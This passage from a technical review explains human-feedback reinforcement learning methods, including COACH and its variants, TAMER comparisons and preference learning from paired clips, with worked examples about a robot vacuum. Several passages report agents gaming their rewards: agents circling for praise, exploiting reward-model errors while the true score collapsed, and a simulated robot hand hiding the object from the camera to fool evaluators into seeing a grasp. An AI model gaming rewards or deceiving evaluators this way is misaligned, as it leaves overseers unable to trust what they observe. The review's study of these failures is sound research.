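Here ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to the numbers in θ, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state s, with less weight on later visits. The agent cannot work out the sum, because it would have to try every action in every state. But a slope can be rewritten as ∇π = π ∇log π, which puts the probability of the action back into the formula. The sum then becomes an average over the states and actions that the agent meets while following its policy:

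$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent can therefore make a small update after each action, and the updates will point in the right direction on average. Subtracting the same number v(s) from the value of every action in a state does not change this average, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and v(s) cancels out. If v(s) is the value of the state, the difference Q(s, a) − v(s) is the advantage.

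In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second component, the critic, estimates the advantage from a coded reward. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s,a)$$

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes this as the human replacing the critic.

Suppose the vacuum stores one preference number per action and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its preference (a rule called softmax). The slope of log π with respect to a preference is then 1 − p for the action taken and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of the action that the preference belongs to. The vacuum crosses with probability 0.90, stops with probability 0.05 and goes round with probability 0.05. This time it stops, and the owner presses +1. With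 a step size α of 0.5, the preference for stopping rises by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, while the preference for crossing falls by 0.45 and that for going round by 0.025. The probability of stopping rises to 0.11, and that of crossing falls to 0.82. The probability of going round rises to 0.07, even though its preference fell, because the preference for crossing fell much more.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

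$$\mathbb{E}[f]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-v(s)$$

for some v(s) that does not depend on the action. This allows a trainer to be generous or harsh overall in a given state, as long as the differences between actions are right. It is still a lot to ask. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer would have to look inside the agent to know its policy. In practice the trainer estimates the policy by watching, and may have mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do.

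A further problem arises if the owner can only press +1 or −1. The crossing vacuum would then get the same +1 for stopping as for going round, although the advantages of the two actions differ by 5. This feedback does not meet the condition, so the proof does not cover it. Training may still work, since the owner would start pressing −1 for stopping as soon as the vacuum's average behaviour was better than stopping.

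### Acting many times a second

A robot that acts 30 times a second will have moved on before its trainer can press anything. MacGlashan and colleagues' practical version, Real-time COACH, handles this with a fixed delay of d steps and with eligibility traces, which are running records of the agent's recent decisions. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action according to its policy and carries it out.
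2. It adds up the signals that have just arrived from the trainer, so that several quick presses count as one strong one.
3. It shrinks each trace by a factor λ and adds the slope for the action it took d steps ago.
4. It changes θ in the direction of the trace that the trainer has chosen, in proportion to the feedback.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$e_\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,e_\lambda+\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f\,e_\lambda$$

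MacGlashan and colleagues ran a robot study in which each step lasted 33 milliseconds and d was 6, so the most recent action that a press could affect was about 0.2 seconds old. They put human reaction delays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. With λ = 0.95, an action from 0.8 seconds before the press has about 40% of the weight of the most recent one it could affect.

The trainer needs a choice of traces because some feedback concerns the last moment and some concerns a long sequence of actions. In the robot study, the button the trainer pressed determined the trace. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight in less than half a second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve the weight. No training session lasted that long, so pressing +4 reinforced almost everything the robot had done up to then.

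Long traces can also make learning unstable. Wang saw this in a pilot study in which some trainers gave very frequent feedback, and warns that it can also happen when presses carry only the sign of the advantage. For the vacuum that usually crosses the rug, the true advantages average 0.9 × (−0.75) + 0.05 × 4.25 + 0.05 × 9.25 = 0 over its own choices, so feedback equal to those advantages has no effect, on average, on the steps that led to the rug. If the owner instead presses −1 for crossing and +1 for anything else, the average is −0.8, and a long trace applies this penalty to earlier steps that may have been good. Wang's remedy is to give trainers separate channels, with a short trace for frequent comments and a long one for judging a whole sequence.

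### Three simulated trainers

Wang's thesis compares COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from reward. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal while avoiding the squares on the direct route. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback: the ordinary task reward, approval of each correct action, or the exact advantage on a random half of the steps. Wang ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

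| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Approval of correct actions | Did badly, circling for praise | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage | Still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best of the three |

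COACH was the only algorithm that handled all three, although it needed a trace to learn from the task reward. Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. TAMER did not converge when feedback came on fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed about equally well whenever feedback came on at least 30% of steps.

The comparison under advantage feedback favours COACH more than one with a human trainer would, because the program calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which a person cannot see. The comparison also used a simplified version of TAMER. Its update rule, as Wang writes it, adds a fraction of every signal to the predicted approval instead of correcting the prediction by its error. Repeated praise would then raise the prediction without limit, and an action the agent favoured early could be hard to displace.

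### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried both methods on a TurtleBot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, or stay still. The trainer gave feedback with a game controller. The robot's input came from image features hand-built to respond to the colours of a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

MacGlashan and colleagues call three of the five behaviours flat, because the trainer taught each of them directly. In one, the robot had to follow the ball. In another, it had to approach the ball when far from it and back off when near. In the third, hiding, it had to back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one. The other two behaviours were compositional. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to drive up to the ball and turn away from it, then to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present,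 the robot was supposed to go back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used the ball as a lure, a method borrowed from animal training. Once the robot followed the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach.

With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking the result. With TAMER, it learned only the three flat ones. In the alternate task, the TAMER-trained robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course when it had to return to the ball.

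This demonstration had a single trainer, one of the co-authors, who tapered and graded the feedback in the way that COACH, but not TAMER, is designed for. The cylinder result also has more to do with traces than with the meaning of feedback, because a press of +4 could apply to the whole approach under COACH but only to the previous 0.8 seconds under TAMER. In later simulations, Wang found that neither method could learn five more complicated tasks built from simpler parts, so the success with the TurtleBot does not show that COACH can combine lessons in general.

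### How praise can undo a lesson

To explain why the TAMER robot forgot what it had learned, MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which it always forgot. The TurtleBot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first used many rapid presses to praise it for staying still, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it with one press, and the robot drove forward.

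Suppose that the robot predicts an approval of 4 for staying, thanks to all those presses, and of 2 for moving. TAMER treats the new press as a label of +1. With a step size of 0.8, the prediction for staying becomes

$$4+0.8\times(1-4)=1.6$$

This is below 2, so the robot moves. The mild praise has lowered its estimate of what staying is worth. With a step size of 0.5, the first press would lower the prediction to 2.5 and the second to 1.75, so the robot would move after two presses instead of one.

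A trainer who praises less as the robot improves will eventually do this. COACH avoids the problem because any positive signal, however weak, raises the probability of the praised action. The example depends on the later version of TAMER, in which quick presses add up to a larger label. If every press counted as a separate +1, the prediction for staying would settle near 1, and a further +1 would not lower it.

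### E-COACH and the missing discount

Trainers give feedback in different ways, and an algorithm has no advance information about which kind it will get. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined what COACH would learn from three kinds of consistent feedback. The trainer might report the immediate reward of each step, give 1 for actions that match the intended policy and 0 for all others, or give the advantage.

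Shah and colleagues trace the weakness of COACH to the discount factor γ. The policy gradient gives less weight to states that the agent reaches later in an attempt, but COACH gives an update at the tenth step as much weight as one at the start. They say it therefore acts as though γ were 1. In their example, the agent stands in the middle of five states. Going left brings a reward of 4 and then another of 10, while going right brings 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so going right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH would go left even then.

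This example assumes a trace that hardly fades. With λ = 0.5, the trace would itself halve the credit that the first move gets for the later reward, and the agent would go right. Shah and colleagues accept that a trace can discount future rewards in this way, but it cannot reduce the weight of states that come late in an attempt.

Their abstract states that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback. In the body of the paper, however, they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge under advantage feedback, and argue only that it can fail under rewards and correct-action feedback. They also cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give one-step rewards, which makes the failure under rewards less of a worry in practice.

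The repaired algorithm, episodic COACH or E-COACH, uses a trace that does not fade (λ = 1) and multiplies each update by γ raised to the number of steps since the start of the attempt:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\gamma^{t}f\,e$$

Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. When the feedback is a reward, the average update is the ordinary policy gradient. When it is the advantage, the feedback on later steps averages out to 0, leaving only the advantage of the action itself. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned from each kind of feedback.

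Shah and colleagues' proof for correct-action feedback assumes that the task never ends, so an agent that always acts correctly collects 1 + γ + γ² + … in total. If the task stops at the goal, an agent can sometimes collect more by delaying the end, as the circling vacuum did. No agent did this in their own test, but Wang's Q-learning agent did with similar feedback.

The repair would also be awkward on a robot like the TurtleBot. With γ = 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, a press ten seconds into an attempt would have only about 5% of the effect of a press at the beginning. A trainer who waited those ten seconds for something worth praising would see almost no response to the praise.

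### Deep COACH

For the TurtleBot study, MacGlashan and colleagues had to decide in advance which colours mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, the network first learned to compress images from random play. It used 10,000 of these images, and human feedback then trained only two small layers of at most 30 units each.

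The agent stores its experience in windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a press. At every time step it draws 16 windows at random and learns from them again, so one press leads to many updates. Reusing old presses is harder to justify for COACH than for TAMER, because a stored press refers to the policy the agent had at the time, and the trainer might judge the same action differently now. Arumugam and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying the slope for each stored action by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If the probability of stopping at the rug has gone from 0.6 to 0.1, an old "good" for stopping has a sixth of its original weight. The correction shrinks the old "good" as the agent abandons the action, but never turns it into the "bad" that the owner would press today.

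The method is also designed to show the trainer results quickly, since someone whose feedback appears to do nothing will become frustrated and give up. The agent always takes its most probable action because a random mixture would be hard to judge, even though the theory behind the update requires random choices. A bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so a few presses from the trainer are enough to make a different action the most probable.

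The original COACH, which lacks that bonus, sometimes got stuck repeating one action on the same compressed images, and no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect the cause was mapping a large input directly to a few outputs. The softmax rule may also have contributed, because the effect of a press on the action taken is proportional to 1 minus that action's probability, so at a probability of 0.999 even a strong "bad" has almost no effect.

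Two of the paper's authors trained the agents on two tasks, slowing the game to a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react. In the first, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to do this reliably after a few attempts, while the original COACH often failed to reach the block. In the second, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned the circuit, though it occasionally strayed into the middle and usually corrected itself. Deep TAMER went round more slowly and stopped often. In some trials it lost the behaviour it had learned and did not recover it. It could also get stuck turning left and right, because the credit it assigned for successive feedback presses overlapped.

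Deep COACH needed fewer than a hundred feedback presses and 10 to 15 minutes per task. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which is consistent with judging improvement, but they knew the theory and may have followed it. Most of their feedback was negative, unlike the feedback people gave TAMER agents on Tetris and Mountain Car.

The results come from five trials of the first task and three of the second, with settings that Arumugam and colleagues tuned informally. Their Deep TAMER agent learned from stored feedback only once every ten steps, while Deep COACH did so at every step, so some of the difference in how quickly the two responded may come from how often they updated rather than how they interpret feedback. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with untrained users to later work, and proposed measuring trainers' satisfaction as well as the agents' performance.

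## Preference learning: comparing pairs of behaviour

In preference learning, people judge recordings of the agent's behaviour, and the agent does not wait for them. The trainers of the Minecraft agent had to judge it as it acted, so they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed. Christiano and colleagues used preference learning in 2017 to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

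### The training loop

Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip of each pair.
3. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the person's answers, and the agent's next steps earn rewards from the new version.

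The person can also call a pair a tie or answer "can't tell". The system discards the pairs marked "can't tell". In most of the benchmark tests, the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short description of each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, because two clips usually start in different places. A robot vacuum might start in the middle of the floor in one clip and stuck in a corner in the other, and its owner should judge only what it does from there.

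Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from the random movements of an untrained agent, so that the reward model had something to start from. After that, they roughly halved how often they asked for comparisons each time the agent's experience doubled.

### Judging recordings instead of live behaviour

Unlike TAMER and COACH, preference learning does not have to allow for the trainer's reaction delay, because the clips determine which steps each judgement covers.

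Preference learning also does not require anyone to watch the agent all the time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of the same project, reports that one agent gathered about 70 hours of experience, in a simulator running much faster than real time, while its evaluator spent less than an hour answering questions. A COACH agent learns only while its trainer is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues consider this infeasible for Atari games, where an agent needs thousands of hours of play.

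Comparisons also stay valid longer than ratings. An owner whose standards rise may later rate the same stop at the rug differently, but will still prefer stopping to crossing, so the system can keep learning from the old answer. Old answers do become less relevant, since a comparison of two clumsy movements helps little once the agent no longer makes either. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers.

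The drawback of preference learning is that the agent responds slowly to feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot learned each of its behaviours in under two minutes, but an agent trained on preferences improves only after the reward model is updated and the agent has practised with it. The agent therefore needs a simulator or a great deal of real experience, and the person cannot see straight away whether an answer helped.

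### From choices to rewards

Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model gives to one step, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these rewards over a clip σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. Chess similarly uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings to predict how likely one is to beat the other.

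Suppose the vacuum stops at the rug in clip 1 and crosses it in clip 2, and the reward model currently gives the clips total rewards of 2 and 1. The model predicts that the owner will pick clip 1 with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

The reward model learns by making the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\big[\,\mu\log p+(1-\mu)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The sum runs over all the answers, and p is the predicted probability that clip 1 wins. The label μ is 1 if the person picked clip 1, 0 if they picked clip 2, and 0.5 for a tie. If the owner picks stopping, as predicted, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the owner picks crossing, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Each answer pushes the two totals apart or together with a force equal to the gap between the answer and the prediction. This force is 0.27 for stopping and 0.73 for crossing, so a surprising answer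 changes the model more than an expected one.

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the answers do not determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also removed the events that normally end an attempt early, such as a robot falling over, because an agent could have learned from those endings that falling is bad without any person having judged it.

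Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. To test whether the algorithm also learned well from comparisons, they had a program supply either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

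### Allowing for random answers

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in total reward between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from p to 0.9p + 0.05. The table gives the loss when a person picks the clip with the lower total.

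| Modelled totals | Loss without the allowance | Loss with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 and 1 | 4.02 | 2.72 |
| 9 and 1 | 8.00 | 2.99 |

The loss now stays below −log 0.05 = 3.00, however large the difference. With totals of 9 and 1, the push of a contrary answer on the reward model falls from almost 1 without the allowance to about 0.006 with it, so one mistaken answer can no longer undo a well-supported estimate. However, a correct answer also has little effect when the reward model is confident and wrong.

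### Which pairs to ask about

Many pairs add almost nothing to the reward model's training because it already predicts the person's answer. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. They draw ten times as many pairs as they need and ask people about those on which the three models' predictions differ most. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' outputs.

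Suppose the three models estimate the probability that the user prefers clip 1. Their estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips, and all 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the system shows the user the first pair because the answer will correct at least one of the models, whereas the clips in the second pair may be equally good.

Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagree most has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues compared it with choosing pairs at random and found that random pairs did better on some tasks. They call their method a crude approximation to asking the questions with the most valuable answers. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no improvement over random pairs and dropped the extra reward models because they slowed training. Lee, Smith and Abbeel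 (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a four-legged walking robot benefited both from this method and from choosing pairs with a predicted preference probability near 0.5, but neither rule helped on two simpler robots.

The ablations used synthetic labels from a program with access to the task's true reward, which picks the clip with the higher total. The program is as reliable on close comparisons as on easy ones, but people may not be. A rule that selects pairs by uncertainty tends to choose close comparisons.

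### Why the questions have to keep coming

The timing of the questions mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so the reward model had little basis for scoring anything better.

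In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the agent and reward model together in any game. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents exploited errors in the reward model, and the modelled reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. These reward models had been trained on answers from a whole training run, so a shortage of clips from late in training cannot fully explain the failure. A new agent explores differently and comes across errors that people have not had a chance to correct. When people keep comparing clips throughout training, they see the exploit and vote against it.

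Evaluators have to notice bad behaviour before they can correct it. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### The 2017 results

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they slightly outperformed the agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually comes before success.

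Atari games took more comparisons, with people making 5,500 for each of seven games, and the agents learned a good deal on most of them. With synthetic labels, 3,300 comparisons were enough for agents to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert they got close eventually but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never got that close.

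The method is meant for tasks that have no score. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using about 900 answers given in less than an hour. According to OpenAI, a reward function for the same trick took two hours to write by hand and produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves, and the evidence that the training worked consists of videos.

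### Where people did worse than a program

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on preferences still uses synthetic labels because labels from real people are too expensive. How well such results apply to real users depends on how closely people's answers match those of the program that generates the labels.

On the simulated robots of 2017, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except that a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from human answers. The instructions had asked contractors to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers may have done worse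 because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or answered in bursts, so that many answers came from the same stage of training. On Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be chance.

In Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own reward. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. Rewarding apparent progress did harm in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. Their contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human answers were clearly worse than synthetic ones on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge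 and Pong, and better only on Beamrider.

Some of this gap comes from how performance is measured. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors reasonably marked the agent down for dying, but the game's score does not. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar case with five volunteers who saw each clip's true total reward printed above it. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

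### Getting more from each answer

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour, so they began with demonstrations. An expert game tester played a few rounds of each of nine Atari games, and the agent learned to imitate the expert before the comparisons started. In some runs, the system also paired clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and automatically marked the expert's as better.

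Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. Agents trained only on preferences made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. But demonstrations require a person who can do the task, a requirement that learning from comparisons was supposed to remove. On Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations made the agent worse.

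Lee and colleagues' method, PEBBLE, uses no demonstrations and makes two other changes. One is that the agent spends its first 10,000 steps exploring before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent moves randomly, so its clips all look alike and people find it hard to say which is better. While exploring, the agent receives a reward for novelty, equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a near neighbour among the states it has already visited. The first clips people compare then show more varied and coherent movement.

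The other change lets the agent reuse its experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because rewards from an older version of the reward model would be out of date. PEBBLE stores all its experience and recalculates the rewards each time the reward model changes. With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE agents walked as well as agents trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but its agents did not do as well as agents trained by the same algorithm on the true reward.

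Both projects also taught behaviours that have no standard reward function:

| Behaviour | Human answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot does repeated backflips | about 900 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Two-legged robot moves forward on one leg | 800 | Christiano and colleagues |
| One-legged robot does a backflip | 50 | Lee and colleagues |
| Cart swings a pole | 50 | Lee and colleagues |
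| Four-legged robot waves a front leg | 200 | Lee and colleagues |
| Two-legged robot walks on both legs | 200 | Lee and colleagues |

The last of these corrects a flaw in a benchmark, where an agent trained on the built-in reward had achieved top scores by walking on one leg.

The drop from 900 answers to 50 for a backflip is impressive, but the comparison is loose. The researchers trained both agents themselves and knew what the algorithm needed, and nobody measured whether the two backflips were equally good.

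### Recent tests with real labellers

Outsiders have since tried the newer methods. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human with synthetic labels on seven simulated robot datasets. The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones. Most datasets showed little difference, but on one walking task the score fell from 108 with synthetic labels to 91 with human ones.

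Ten people from outside the research team each compared 50 pairs of clips per task in a test reported in *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026). The tasks were pressing a button and opening a door with a simulated robot arm. Each agent learned from one person's answers. The recordings came from four policies that ranged from poor to good, and the baseline was behaviour cloning, which copies recorded behaviour.

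| Method | Button press, success | Door opening, success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45% | 74% |
| Best earlier preference method | 55% | 77% |
| PAWS, simpler network | 56% | 86% |
| PAWS, Transformer network | 57% | 82% |

The lead on the button task is well within the margin of error, but the lead on the door task is more convincing. Three of the five earlier preference methods did worse than copying on the door task, so fifty answers from one person can evidently make performance worse if the method handles them badly.

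Taranovic and colleagues blame a mismatch in how those methods use the reward model. A comparison constrains only a clip's total. If a four-step clip of the vacuum has a total of 2, each step might be worth 0.5, or the first step might be worth 2 and the rest nothing, and the comparisons fit both equally well. Reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores for single steps, which nobody ever judged. PAWS scores whole clips instead. The agent imitates recorded clips, giving more weight to clips with higher totals and equal weight to every action within a clip. The totals are sums of advantages, since PAWS rests on a different account of what people compare. In tests with 500 synthetic labels on ten tasks, this gave an average success rate of 78%, against 63 to 67% when the agent learned from single steps. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weighting is also a weakness,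 because the agent copies the bad actions in a clip along with the good ones.

PAWS collects all its answers in advance, an approach that had worked poorly in 2017. It can do this because it limits how far the new policy may move from the recorded behaviour, so the agent is less likely to reach situations that nobody compared.

Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, applied preference learning to a real humanoid robot that packs objects into a box, puts a bottle into a carrier and passes a plate from one hand to the other. People compared 100 pairs of recordings. An AI model that can interpret video had proposed several sequences of step-by-step rewards for each recording, and Chen and colleagues kept the sequences whose totals best matched the human choices. They then trained a reward model on these. The human choices thus selected among the AI model's proposals, which supplied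 the detail about single steps that comparisons lack. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, the robot's success rate was close to 100%. The robot had started from two hours of demonstrations per task, which an operator gave by remote control, so the method required much more human work than the comparisons alone.

A comparison can also provide more information if the person gives a reason for their choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user first drives a car for a few minutes in a simulator that a neural network has learned from old recordings. The user makes some mistakes on purpose to provide clips of unsafe driving. When comparing clips, the user also says whether either is unsafe. With the paper's suggested weights, the label μ is 1 if clip 1 wins because clip 2 is unsafe,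 and 0.75 if it wins for any other reason. The loss for a label of 0.75 is smallest when the clips' total rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. A label of 1 keeps pushing the totals apart, so unsafe driving ends up with a much lower reward than merely slow driving. In tests with real users, the reasons made the driving significantly safer in some cases, though they may also have reduced performance.

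### The same method in language models

Chatbot developers also use this method. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and a whole answer takes the place of a clip. Paid labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score well. Developers frequently add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, as Taranovic and colleagues note. An AI model can replace the labellers at lower cost, but it may disagree with people when the choice is close. *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound rather than text, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality, little better than chance. People then labelled all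 9,146 of the paper's hard pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It suits developers who already have a fixed set of comparisons, but leaves them without a separate reward model to score new answers. Given a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model π₀, any policy π is the best choice for some reward. For an answer y, that reward is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ plus a term that is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels out. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $\hat R$ and trains the language model by minimising the loss. Taranovic and colleagues argue that direct methods like this struggle when comparisons are scarce. In their robot tests with synthetic labels, a related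 method called CPL had an average success rate of 43% with 50 comparisons, against 46% for plain copying. With 500 comparisons, CPL reached 68%, against 57% for copying.

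## How much time and effort explicit feedback takes

An owner who trains a robot vacuum spends far more time than it takes to press a button. They have to learn what the buttons do, watch the vacuum, and decide what they think of each move. With TAMER or COACH they also have to press before the moment has passed. They repeat this until the vacuum has learned, and meanwhile they cannot get on with whatever they bought the vacuum to free them for. The three methods make different demands:

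| Cost to the user | TAMER | COACH | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the interface | Two keys | Two keys, sometimes a third to praise a long sequence | Four answers: either clip, a tie, or "can't tell" |
| Watching | The whole session | The whole session | Only the clips |
| Deciding | Was that good? | Was that better than usual? | Which clip is better? |
| Reacting in time | Yes | Yes | No |
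| Repeating | Until the right action ranks first | Until the agent has the right habits | Often hundreds or thousands of answers |
| Time away from the user's own task | One unbroken session | One unbroken session | Short spells, spread over the agent's training |

Faster computers do not reduce the time a live trainer spends watching the agent. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a better processor does not help a robot acting ten times a second collect ten thousand samples any sooner. Collecting them takes nearly 17 minutes, and a live trainer has to watch the whole time. Someone who compares clips sees only a small part of what the agent does, but has to be available throughout training because the agent keeps needing new comparisons.

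Some of the burden of giving feedback results in a worse agent rather than a longer session. Knox and colleagues observed informally that trainers usually consider a range of behaviour good enough, and they suggest that this range may widen when a trainer gets bored.

### A simple account of the time

The user's total time is roughly

$$T=T_{\text{prep}}+T_{\text{watch}}+n\,s$$

where $T_{\text{prep}}$ is the time spent on instructions and practice, $T_{\text{watch}}$ is the time spent watching or waiting, n is the number of answers, and s is the extra time that each answer takes.

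With live feedback, the last term is close to 0 because the trainer gives feedback while watching. Deep TAMER's 15-minute session would have taken just as long with half as many button presses.

In preference learning, the last term makes up most of the total, and s includes the time spent viewing the clips. Christiano and colleagues trained a backflip with about 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, or under 4 seconds each on average. The table applies that figure to the other preference runs, assuming their answers took no longer.

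| Training run | Who gave the feedback | Preparation | Time on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | Nine trainers | 10 min of practice | 15 min |
| COACH, TurtleBot, one behaviour | A co-author | Already knew the method | Under 2 min |
| Deep COACH, Minecraft, one task | Two co-authors | Already knew the method | 10–15 min |
| Preferences, backflip, 900 answers | The researchers | Already knew the method | Under 1 hour |
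| Preferences, simulated robot, 700 answers | Contractors | Short description of the task | Up to 47 min |
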